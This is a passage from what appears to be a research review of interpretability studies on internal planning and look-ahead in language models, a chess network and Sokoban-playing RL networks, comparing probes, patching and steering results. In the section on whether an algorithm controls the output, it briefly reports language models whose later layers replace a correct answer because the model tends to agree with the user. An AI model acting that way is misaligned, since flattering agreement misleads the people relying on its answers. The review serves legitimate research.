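| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | A different ending, with a line rewritten to reach it |
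| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Word features at earlier tokens | The next word, a later word and the ending all change |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound features at the end of the first line | A new rhyme, and words that suit it better |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Average activations at the last word or line break | A new rhyme, and words that lead to it without the first line |
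| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | All activations at the last word or line break | Any word with the new rhyme |

The results for Qwen3 are consistent with one another. Suppose the sound at the end of the first line slightly influences the model's choice of words throughout the next line, but the model picks the rhyming word only near the end. Steering at the last word would then change the rhyme, and the words in between would lead toward it a little more often than chance. The line break would have no special role, and a strict test of backward planning would find little evidence of it. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition, but the model would not have chosen its ending in advance.

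Model size explains some of the remaining differences. Planning for "an" improved steadily with size in Qwen3, and in Gemma-3 only the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, used the line break. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not use it, so size alone is not enough to produce this behavior. Ma and Rui do not know whether Gemma-3-27B differs because of its architecture or its training.

Whether a model plans also depends on the task. Choosing between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in English text and requires anticipating only the word after the article. Couplets are much rarer, and a model can rhyme fairly well by waiting until the end of the line to choose the rhyming word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those that reduce prediction error most. If so, a model may plan in one task but not in another, as Gemma-2-2B appears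 to do.

All these models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight model, and the largest open model in these studies has 70 billion parameters. If the trend within Qwen3 continues, much stronger models may plan over longer distances, but the Llama result shows that researchers would have to test each one.

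## Does a chess network that plays without external search look ahead?

Look-ahead is easier to test in chess than in text, because a chess program can work out the best future moves and researchers can check whether a network represents them. The best-studied case is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. The network can also choose a move by itself. Experiments on Leela suggest that such a network can look a few moves ahead in difficult positions, although Orseau and colleagues described a similar network, AlphaGo's, as entirely reactive. The evidence that Leela's network compares alternatives is weaker, and the results of its look-ahead do not always determine its move.

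### Learning from a search

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's network and search work together. The network has two outputs. Its policy gives a probability to every legal move, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore what could happen next. From the current position, and from each later one it reaches, it follows the move a with the highest

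Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated after move a, and P(a) is the probability the policy gives that move. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the average for each move on the path to that position. When the search ends, Leela plays the move it has tried most often.

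Leela generates training data by playing against itself with the search switched on. The policy then learns to match the share of the search's visits that each move received. If 80% of the visits went to a knight move, training pushes the policy's probability for that move toward 80%. The policy therefore learns to predict the search's result in a single forward pass.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the Leela network they studied learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Any look-ahead in it could come from imitating those searches, so it would not show that RL can produce look-ahead without search during training.

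Running the policy alone means giving the network the current board, computing its 15 layers once and playing the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Nothing outside the network tries out moves or evaluates the resulting positions. A similar Leela network playing this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which Jenner and colleagues describe as below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

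### A sacrifice that pays off two moves later

A strong player can handle many positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that seemed to require calculation. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded those in which a Leela network less than 1% of the main network's size gave any of the winning side's moves more than 10% probability. They then kept only puzzles that the main network solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500. In 83% of these, compared with 47% before filtering, the reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

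In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black must capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. No other first move wins. The knight move just loses a piece if judged only by Black's reply, so the reason to play it is the rook move that follows.

Leela's network is a transformer that treats the board's 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens, so researchers can patch the activations for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues took these activations from a slightly altered position, with a pawn added or removed or another piece moved. They chose alterations that made the main network stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the small one, so that the difference would matter mainly to a player that calculates moves ahead.

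In the knight puzzle, the two boards differed only on h6, so patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, as expected. Patching g6 had the largest effect in the late layers, because the network computes a move's probability from the squares where the move starts and ends. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although no piece would land there until two moves later.

The same pattern held across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move would end lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

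This information could reach the present move through an attention head in layer 12 that often connects the two destination squares (h4 and g6 in the example). The head uses 4,096 numbers to set how much each square reads from every other. Setting the one number for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting all the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the connection in some puzzles, but cutting it did less damage in most. In puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square, cutting this connection did less damage than cutting the other 4,095.

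Other heads mostly connect squares that a particular piece could move between. Of the network's 360 heads, 29 do this for the rook. These heads could compute what a rook would attack from h4. To test this, Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with longer solutions and stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from its future square. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square instead, had little effect.

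Finally, they trained a probe to predict the destination of the player's second move, given the destination of the first. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. This control shows that the probe could not solve the puzzles from an untrained network's activations. But a probe on a trained network might compute the second move itself from the threats and weak squares that the network represents, so the patching results are stronger evidence of look-ahead.

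Those results could also arise if the network recognises a familiar pattern, such as a knight that can reach g6, a rook that can reach h4 and an exposed king. Activations at h4 would matter for recognising that pattern even if the network never calculated what follows from each move. The results for the piece heads make this explanation less likely, since they suggest that the network applies general knowledge of how a piece would move from a square it has not yet reached. The look-ahead interpretation remains disputed, and *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a response on the forum LessWrong, presents the sceptical view.

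### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested how far ahead the same network looks. Patching the destination square of the fifth move (counting both sides' moves) affected the network's choice of first move in most groups of puzzles, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was strong when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to, and weak when the player was about to capture on the square the opponent had moved to. The third move showed the same pattern, and the head in layer 12 carried information from both the third and fifth moves. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism for different points in a line.

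Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, four by the player and three by the opponent. The evidence for the seventh move is thin. Patching its destination had only a small effect, and a probe identified it only slightly more often than a probe on a random network.

Cruz also examined positions with two plausible lines of play. Leela had to give at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and at least 70% to each later move in both lines. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met these and several other conditions. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, so both continuations influenced its choice.

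This is the closest these experiments come to showing search, but it does not show that the network compares outcomes. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the probability of others. Patching would have the same effect if the network recognised two patterns separately and played the move associated with the stronger pattern. The head in layer 12 also seemed to handle each line separately, which fits either explanation. To establish search, researchers would have to find where the network represents how good the end of each line is, then show that swapping those evaluations makes it switch moves.

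Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network compares alternative lines of play, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. There is considerably better evidence that the network looks ahead along a single line. In puzzles selected to require calculation, it represents its own later move and uses that representation to choose its present one.

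### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Cruz noticed that the head in layer 12 still attended to the squares of a winning line in some puzzles where Leela chose a different move. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to see which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The method removes everything the later layers would add and sends the result to the network's output. They found many puzzles in which the network would have chosen the right move at an earlier layer but played a different one.

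In one puzzle, the queen can capture on f1 and force checkmate. Two layers before the last, this move had a probability of 88%. After the next layer it had 31%. In the final output it had 6%, and the most probable move was to pull the queen back to c8, at 37%.

Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that they call "forgotten", in which the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the final one. These puzzles are unusually hard. In a broader set of 10,000, the network solved 88.6%, and the study's other figures imply that about 450 were forgotten, roughly two-fifths of the failures.

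The network can favour the right move in an earlier layer without look-ahead. In the queen puzzle, the capture was already the top-ranked move after the first layer, and the early layers often favour captures in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the future square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles tested, 85.9% met this standard. Probes identified the future move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

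To test whether look-ahead had put the right move first, they took 2,068 of these puzzles in which that move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the connection in layer 12 moved it out of first place in 29.9% of cases. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% when they cut the strongest other connection in each head. The 29.9% and 44.4% are minimum estimates of look-ahead's effect, because the information may also travel by other routes. In the remaining cases, more than half of the total, something simpler, such as a preference for captures, may have put the right move first.

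The moves that replaced the solutions were usually safer. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned priors, meaning preferences that work well in most positions but carry over to ones where they don't. To test this, they steered the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the broader set, steering in random directions helped much less.

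This result supports their explanation but does not rule out other causes. In the broader set, the same steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. It must therefore work partly by making bold moves more likely, which helps in a collection full of sacrifices. Steering at an early layer gives better evidence of an override. In the forgotten puzzles that early steering recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the improvement in its log odds appeared in the final layer.

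The training objective does not explain the failures. Leela's training search, run on the forgotten puzzles, gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the policy would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training. The last layer also improves play overall. In a tournament, the full network was rated 2268, while a player that used the second-to-last layer's choices was rated 1670.

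### Whether an algorithm controls the output

Finding an algorithm inside a network does not show that the algorithm determines the output. In the forgotten puzzles, probes and causal interventions both found look-ahead, yet the network played the wrong move. A causal intervention may not reveal this gap because it usually measures a change in probability. In the queen puzzle, cutting the connection in layer 12 lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead clearly had an effect, but the network would not have played the capture with or without the connection.

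Something similar may happen in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer could be read from a model's middle layers but later layers replaced it, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. If later layers overrode the result of a search in a base model, RL could weaken the override without changing the search, and a probe for the search might find no difference between the checkpoints before and after RL. Researchers would therefore have to test each checkpoint on cases where the search and the model's habits lead to different outputs, and count how often the model's output matches the search result.

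## Can RL alone produce internal search?

Leela's network learned from a search that ran during training, so its look-ahead may imitate that search. Networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban provide a cleaner test because researchers trained them from random weights with RL alone, without any search program. The best-studied design builds routes for the boxes, drops routes that run into walls and chooses between competing ones. This is good evidence that RL alone can produce a simple internal search, but it is less clear that the network represents an objective of its own.

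### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Whether a move is good may depend on what has to happen dozens of moves later.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on 900,000 levels. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost a little for every move. The training was model-free, meaning that the network learned only from these rewards and had no separate component for predicting each move's effect.

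The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It is recurrent, so it carries its activations over between passes and between moves. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board. The numbers for a square depend mostly on those for the squares around it.

After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of new levels, while a network with built-in simulation of future moves solved 84%.

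### Extra computing steps as a test

Extra time may help a program that works out its answer step by step, but not one that looks up a stored answer. To test for this, Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. The extra steps improved the network's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid layout, did not improve.

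The gain suggests that the network refines its answer over repeated passes, but it could do this without comparing alternatives. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that marks dead ends until only the correct path is left. Such a network would presumably need more passes for a longer maze, even though it never has to compare complete paths.

The test can also miss planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a one-layer version of the network that solved only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels when it had five extra steps. They could still read plans from its activations and change its behaviour by altering those activations.

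### Reading a plan from the board

Bush and colleagues worked mostly on a three-layer network, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the player would step onto it again, and whether and in which direction the player would push a box off it again. To make a prediction about a square, a probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square.

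They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right (1 is perfect). In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, and the player probe scored about 0.82. Probes given the board itself instead of the activations scored only about 0.4 for box directions, even when their input included the neighbouring squares.

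That comparison is weak evidence, because a simple probe that sees only a small patch of the board has little chance of solving the puzzle. The small size of the probes is stronger evidence. A probe that reads only 32 numbers from one square could hardly work out a route across the board, so the network must have already worked out most of it.

The plan resembles a set of arrows drawn on the board, with no indication of when each move will happen. Bush and colleagues looked for a list of future actions, such as "left in three moves", but probes that read an entire layer did only slightly better than probes that read the board.

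The researchers then decoded the arrows after each pass. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the player from reaching another box and target. A few passes later, the plan switched to a longer route. In other levels, the plan first took two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

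The researchers chose these examples from levels they had designed, but they also ran more systematic tests. Across 1,000 levels, the decoded plans became more accurate during five extra steps. In another set of levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target would block a corridor with a second box at the far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the plan spreads back from the far end and has to reach the entrance before the first push.

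### Changing the plan

To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They added the probe's direction for "never" entering a square to the activations at each square on the short path, and its direction for entering a square to the activations at the start of the long path. They counted the intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long path.

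| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 90 to 99%, depending on the layer | 28 to 34% |
| A box | 56 to 81% | 4 to 32% |

The random directions sometimes worked, so disruption alone may account for part of the effect, but the difference is large. The intervention marked only the first square of the long route, and in the examples shown, the network filled in the rest of the plan.

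In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a network of the same design. Their box probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They used it to change the planned direction of a box at thousands of moments in difficult levels, and the network followed the change 49% of the time. The network seemed to resist changes that would obviously trap a box, which may explain some of the failures. When the researchers forced a poor plan on it and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one.

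Changing the player's planned direction worked only 7% of the time, far less often than in the levels that Bush and colleagues designed. The two studies used different interventions and different levels, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. One possibility is that the network mainly plans the boxes' paths and works out the player's path from them.

### When plans appear during training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of the network's 250 million training steps, and trained new probes for each one. Most of the plan representation appeared early in training. The checkpoints with the most readable plans also gained the most from five extra steps of computation.

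Many things improve together early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence that the plans cause the gain. In a second, more specific result, the checkpoints that solved more levels with extra steps also had plans that improved more during those steps.

The network in the 2024 study also learned to take extra time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every move reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle (an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.68 at similar moments in other levels), and they improved faster while it circled.

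Most of the gain from extra steps appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. On medium-difficulty levels, the gain later declined slowly, perhaps because the network had become better at pausing when it needed to. A smaller gain at a later checkpoint therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network plans less.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights of the same network produce a plan. They could read the plan without probes because 59 of the network's 96 channels directly show where a box or the player will move. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

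Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

The network builds a route in four steps:

1. **Start.** Weights that read the board activate the path channels near boxes and targets.
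2. **Extend.** On each pass, other weights copy this activity to the next square, working forward from the box and backward from the target. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. **Prune.** Walls produce negative activity, which stops the route and then spreads back along it. This weakens the route until an alternative can take over.
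4. **Select.** When routes call for different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the pruning step by turning the negative activity at some walls positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route had just faded next to a square with negative activity. The change kept that part active in 85% of cases in the long-term plan channels and 49% in the short-term ones.

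To test selection, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The chess experiments had not traced a mechanism like this one, in which alternatives compete and one wins.

The competition between directions emerged between 10 and 19 million steps into the 2-billion-step training run. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension weights, and most also showed the competition.

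### Does the network have an objective?

In 2024, the same research group concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had found no sign that it represented several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found competing routes in the path channels and proposed that the strength of a route's activity serves as its value. On that basis, they call the network a mesa-optimizer.

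If this strength is a value, it is an unusual one. The training reward penalised every move, so a shorter route should have a higher value, but the activity does not measure length. The researchers showed this by giving the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally chooses short routes because they take fewer passes to complete.

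The network therefore generates candidate routes, tests whether they can reach a target and uses the result to choose its move. This meets the third rung of the earlier ladder of evidence, at least in a modest form. The case for calling the network an optimizer under the 2019 definition is weaker, because that requires an explicitly represented objective. Some channels represent where the targets are, but the aim of getting boxes onto them seems to be built into the weights that start and extend routes. The researchers did not find a separate representation of the goal that they could swap for another. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list "sort of a value function" among the findings.

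The network's range of goals is also narrow. It can plan for targets in new places, but it can't be given any task except pushing boxes onto them. Similarly, according to the post on the maze network, that network can connect any two points and is "technically a learned optimizer", but it is of little use for studying more capable ones.

The researchers also can't explain how the Sokoban network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

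### What carries over to language models

Recurrence makes this kind of search easier to learn because the network can use the same extension weights on every pass. A transformer would have to learn similar steps in several layers. That may be possible, because Bush and colleagues also trained a 24-block network without recurrence, and its plans for the boxes became more accurate until about the tenth block. But Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that RL may not use a language model's full depth effectively. If so, RL might not build a search that needs many layers.

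The Sokoban network is also unusually easy to interpret. Its activations have the same layout as the board, and the researchers could guess what a plan would contain. Interpretation was harder even when Bush and colleagues trained the same type of network on a different game, a small version of Pac-Man. Their original probe for the player's path had little success. Predicting only the next 16 steps worked better, but they still weren't sure what the network represented. A language model has no board layout to guide researchers, and a plan for a proof or a program could take many forms.

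Researchers also knew the goal, which is the same in every Sokoban level, so they could tell a sensible plan from a poor one by checking whether the boxes reached their targets. A language model's goal, by contrast, can change with each prompt.

Any search in the Sokoban networks must have developed during RL, whereas search in a tuned language model could have developed during pretraining. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) studied an intermediate case, in which models learned about a cube puzzle in pretraining and then trained on it with RL. The more accurately probes could read the state of the cube, the more the models gained from RL. This suggests that RL builds on what pretraining provides, but a model can represent the state of a puzzle without searching for a solution.

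The test with extra computing steps has no exact equivalent for a transformer. Letting a model write more before it answers gives it more computation, but also lets it record intermediate results in the text. Adding meaningless tokens instead prevents this, but they add positions to compute in, not layers to run in sequence. A model could therefore fail to benefit from those tokens even if it searched within its existing layers.

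The Sokoban network may be most useful to language model researchers as a positive control, because they can check whether a proposed test for search detects the network's internal search.

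## Is planning stronger in tuned models than in base models?

The Sokoban networks learned to plan during RL, but a language model may already plan a little before any tuning. Tuned models usually score higher than their base versions on tests of planning, but their answers are also more uniform, so a probe may predict them more easily even if the models plan no more than before. Causal tests suggest that tuning mostly improves planning the base model could already do. None of these comparisons separates the effect of RL from that of the rest of post-training.

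### Predicting a response before it begins

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested whether a model's activations at the end of a prompt carry information about the whole response. They trained small probes to predict six properties of the response from these activations, using base and tuned versions of four open-weight models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, with 7 or 8 billion parameters).

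| What the probe predicts | What the model has to do | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Answer an open-ended request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps |
| Story character | Continue a story by introducing an animal | Four animals |
| Final answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | Five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | Right or wrong |
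| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then support it or express doubt | Matches the facts or not |

The probes beat guessing on all six properties in both base and tuned models. They were more accurate on tuned models, most clearly for length and number of steps, where their predictions followed the true values closely. The correlations in base models were positive but weaker. Dong and colleagues conclude that models learn to plan the content of a response in pretraining, but that fine-tuning must further strengthen their ability to plan its structure.

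Differences in prompting could explain part of the gap. The tuned models received a request in chat format, while the base models received several worked examples to imitate. In the story task, those examples featured an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel. The prompt affects both what a model writes and what its activations represent at the end of the prompt.

The probes' data also included activations from partway through responses, which the researchers cut off several tokens before the key information. In the maths task, the probe predicted how many steps remained, so text that had already reached "Step 5" would give it a strong clue. This could favour the tuned models if they number their steps more regularly.

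A probe could also do well on the last two properties by recognising hard questions, even if the model had not settled on an answer, because whether an answer will be right depends partly on how hard the question is.

Dong and colleagues did not test whether the information influences the response. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment and found that patching in another prompt's activations at the end of the prompt rarely made the model write that prompt's animal. They also point out that the words before the animal rarely prepare for it. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but many other animals are small and curious, so even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, it did not noticeably write toward it.

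The causal evidence is better for length. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a linear probe on a model's activations for a question predicted how many reasoning tokens the model would write, with a correlation of 0.84. Steering along the corresponding direction changed the number of tokens. The activations therefore have some control over length, but they might represent the question's difficulty rather than a planned length. A representation of difficulty could make the model more likely to continue at each step, without any plan for the total length.

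### Shared passages in tuned answers

If a tuned model works from a plan, separate answers to the same question might have the same outline. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base models and from versions tuned with RL from human feedback (RLHF). On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a passage of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. When asked to compare Python with JavaScript, Llama 2's RLHF version repeated the same passages in the same order across its answers, with different text in between. The base model's answers had no such structure.

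Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and suggest that the spans act as an implicit blueprint. They argue that planning becomes more useful the more reliably an agent can choose what happens next, and that an agent whose actions made no difference would have no reason to plan. A model writing a long answer has to continue from its own earlier words, so it benefits from steering toward passages it can complete reliably. But a good predictor of human text has to preserve the uncertainty about what people will write. Li and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between acting and predicting.

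The RLHF models predicted ordinary text worse than their base models in all nine collections tested, including conversations with chat assistants. Further training on the same kind of text did not close the gap. Overconfidence alone does not explain it, because the RLHF models also did worse at guessing the last word of a passage, where the score depended only on how they ranked the possible words. The 7-billion-parameter base model needed 7.6 guesses on average, and its RLHF version needed 10.0. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6.

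Both findings could occur without planning. A model could repeat its anchor spans without shaping the earlier text to lead up to them, much as a person might end every letter with "I look forward to hearing from you" out of habit. To show that the spans work as a plan, researchers would have to suppress the representation of a later span and check whether the text leading up to it changes. Worse prediction of ordinary text could also be due to forgetting, since training a network on a narrower range of text often makes it worse at the rest.

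### Is tuned text simply easier to predict?

Li and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Llama 2 7B to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the RLHF model's own text than for the base model's own text. The researchers attribute this to the RLHF model generating text whose later tokens are more predictable. When each model continued its own text, the RLHF model gave its top choice an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well below 70% for the base model. On text written by people, the RLHF model was slightly less certain than the base model.

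In a second test, Li and colleagues had each model process the other's text and trained probes to predict what came next. The base model's activations predicted RLHF text better than the RLHF model's activations predicted base text. The researchers suggest that the RLHF model may contain only a subset of the information in the base model. But this comparison changes both the text and the model. If RLHF text is easier for any model to predict, we would expect this result even if both sets of activations were equally informative.

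A more useful test would compare how well the two models' activations predict the same text. A tuned model that had become better at looking ahead in general should have an advantage on both its own text and the base model's. If it had an advantage only on its own text, familiarity could explain it.

The same problem affects the probes for whole responses. Dong and colleagues balanced the classes, so a probe could not succeed just because a tuned model usually wrote about one animal. They also had every model choose its most likely token, which removed the randomness of sampling. But suppose the tuned model introduces a duck whenever the story mentions a pond, while the base model's choice between a duck, a frog and a turtle depends on small details of the wording. A probe that detects ponds would do better on the tuned model, even if neither model chose its animal until just before writing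 it.

Several controls would help:

- **A probe given only the prompt text.** Researchers could train a separate small network to predict the response from the words of the prompt. If it did as well as a probe on the model's activations, the probe's success would not be evidence of a plan. It would not rule one out either, because any plan also depends on the prompt.
- **Equal entropy.** Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. Researchers could sample many responses to each prompt and compare the models only on prompts where both are equally uncertain about the property in question.
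- **Identical continuations.** Researchers could give both models the same prompt and the same response, so that neither has an easier future to predict.

Some studies have used partial versions of these controls. Ma and Rui compared their probes for future tokens with a baseline that used only token frequencies. On general text, the probes were less accurate for more distant tokens, and at eight tokens ahead they were no longer clearly better than the baseline, so distant tokens are not always readable. The control is partial because the baseline ignores the prompt, which makes it much easier to beat than one that uses the prompt.

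Li and colleagues approximated equal entropy by restricting the base model to more likely tokens until its answers were about as varied in wording as the RLHF model's. The RLHF answers still shared far more long passages. In a similar comparison, the RLHF model remained more confident about its own text. However, even with overall variety matched, the RLHF model's variety was concentrated between the anchor spans, so a probe would still predict the spans easily.

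Sampling the base model at a lower temperature would provide another check without training the model further. The activations at the end of the prompt would stay the same, because the model computes them before it chooses a token. If a probe trained on those activations predicted the less random responses better, the improvement would come entirely from the change in the responses. Researchers could then see how much of the gap between base and tuned models is due to less random responses.

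*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of base models and models trained with RL on identical continuations. On maths answers written by the RL models, the probabilities differed most at the first two tokens. Starting the base model's answer with an opening that RL favours brought its accuracy close to the RL model's. This matters for probes at the end of a prompt, where the model is about to choose its opening. If RL makes the model settle on one opening, and that opening largely determines the answer's format and length, a probe could predict both without finding any representation of the later text.

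Identical continuations have a drawback, because a model processing someone else's answer can predict it but cannot be following its own plan for it. Matching entropy would also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure if Li and colleagues are right that models plan by making their own future output predictable.

Even a well-controlled probe's results would have several possible explanations. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that a probe may find valid alternatives in a model's activations because the model represents how things in its environment are related, because it has worked out the consequences of each option, or because the probe itself has learned to reconstruct them. Only the second explanation resembles planning. Researchers need to intervene on the model to distinguish between these explanations.

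### Causal comparisons of base and tuned models

Nainani and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on the 24 programming problems they could classify as planned or improvised. The base model solved all 11 problems that the tuned model had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned model had solved by planning. If the base model's six failures had been spread at random over the 24 problems, all six would have been on planned ones only about 1.3% of the time.

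The pattern is therefore probably real, but the planned problems may have been harder. The comparison also favoured the tuned model because it used only problems that the tuned model had solved, so the base model could at best match it. A fairer comparison would include problems that only the base model solved.

The researchers found that the base model often had plans too, but they were sometimes for the wrong thing. In the tetrahedral number problem from an earlier section, it had competing plans and followed the wrong one. In another problem, the task was to make the largest possible number from a list of digits. The tuned model had features for "sort" active before it wrote the first line of code, and it solved the problem by sorting the digits. The base model had features for "max" instead, never sorted the digits and failed. When the researchers suppressed the "sort" features in the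 tuned model, it also began with a "max" variable and failed.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. Their examples support the claim that tuning refines planning better than the claim that it doesn't create it, because they found features using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model. These autoencoders may miss features that tuning added.

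The study of rhyming couplets by Maar and colleagues covers many more models, nearly all in both base and tuned versions. The tuned versions rhymed more often and generally scored higher on measures of planning, which the researchers take as a sign that post-training may boost planning. But all the measures rose with rhyming ability, and rhyme planning is harder to detect in a model that rarely rhymes.

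When steered toward a new rhyme, most models produced it about as often as they rhymed without steering. The only clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which rhymed least often. Relative to how often each model rhymed at all, steering therefore worked about as well in most base models as in tuned ones, so much of the apparent improvement in planning may just be better rhyming.

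The base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B also responded strongly to steering at the line break, where Claude's candidate endings had appeared. These are the open models most like Claude in this respect, so the response of their base versions is the best evidence that planning can precede tuning, although they may represent only a rhyme sound at the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen's results for base models suggest that the effect of tuning depends on the task. They tested base and tuned versions of Qwen3 on choosing "a" or "an" before a noun, and "is" or "are" before a stated number of animals. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" correctly slightly more often than their tuned versions. Both versions handled "are" well, but only the tuned models used "is" reliably.

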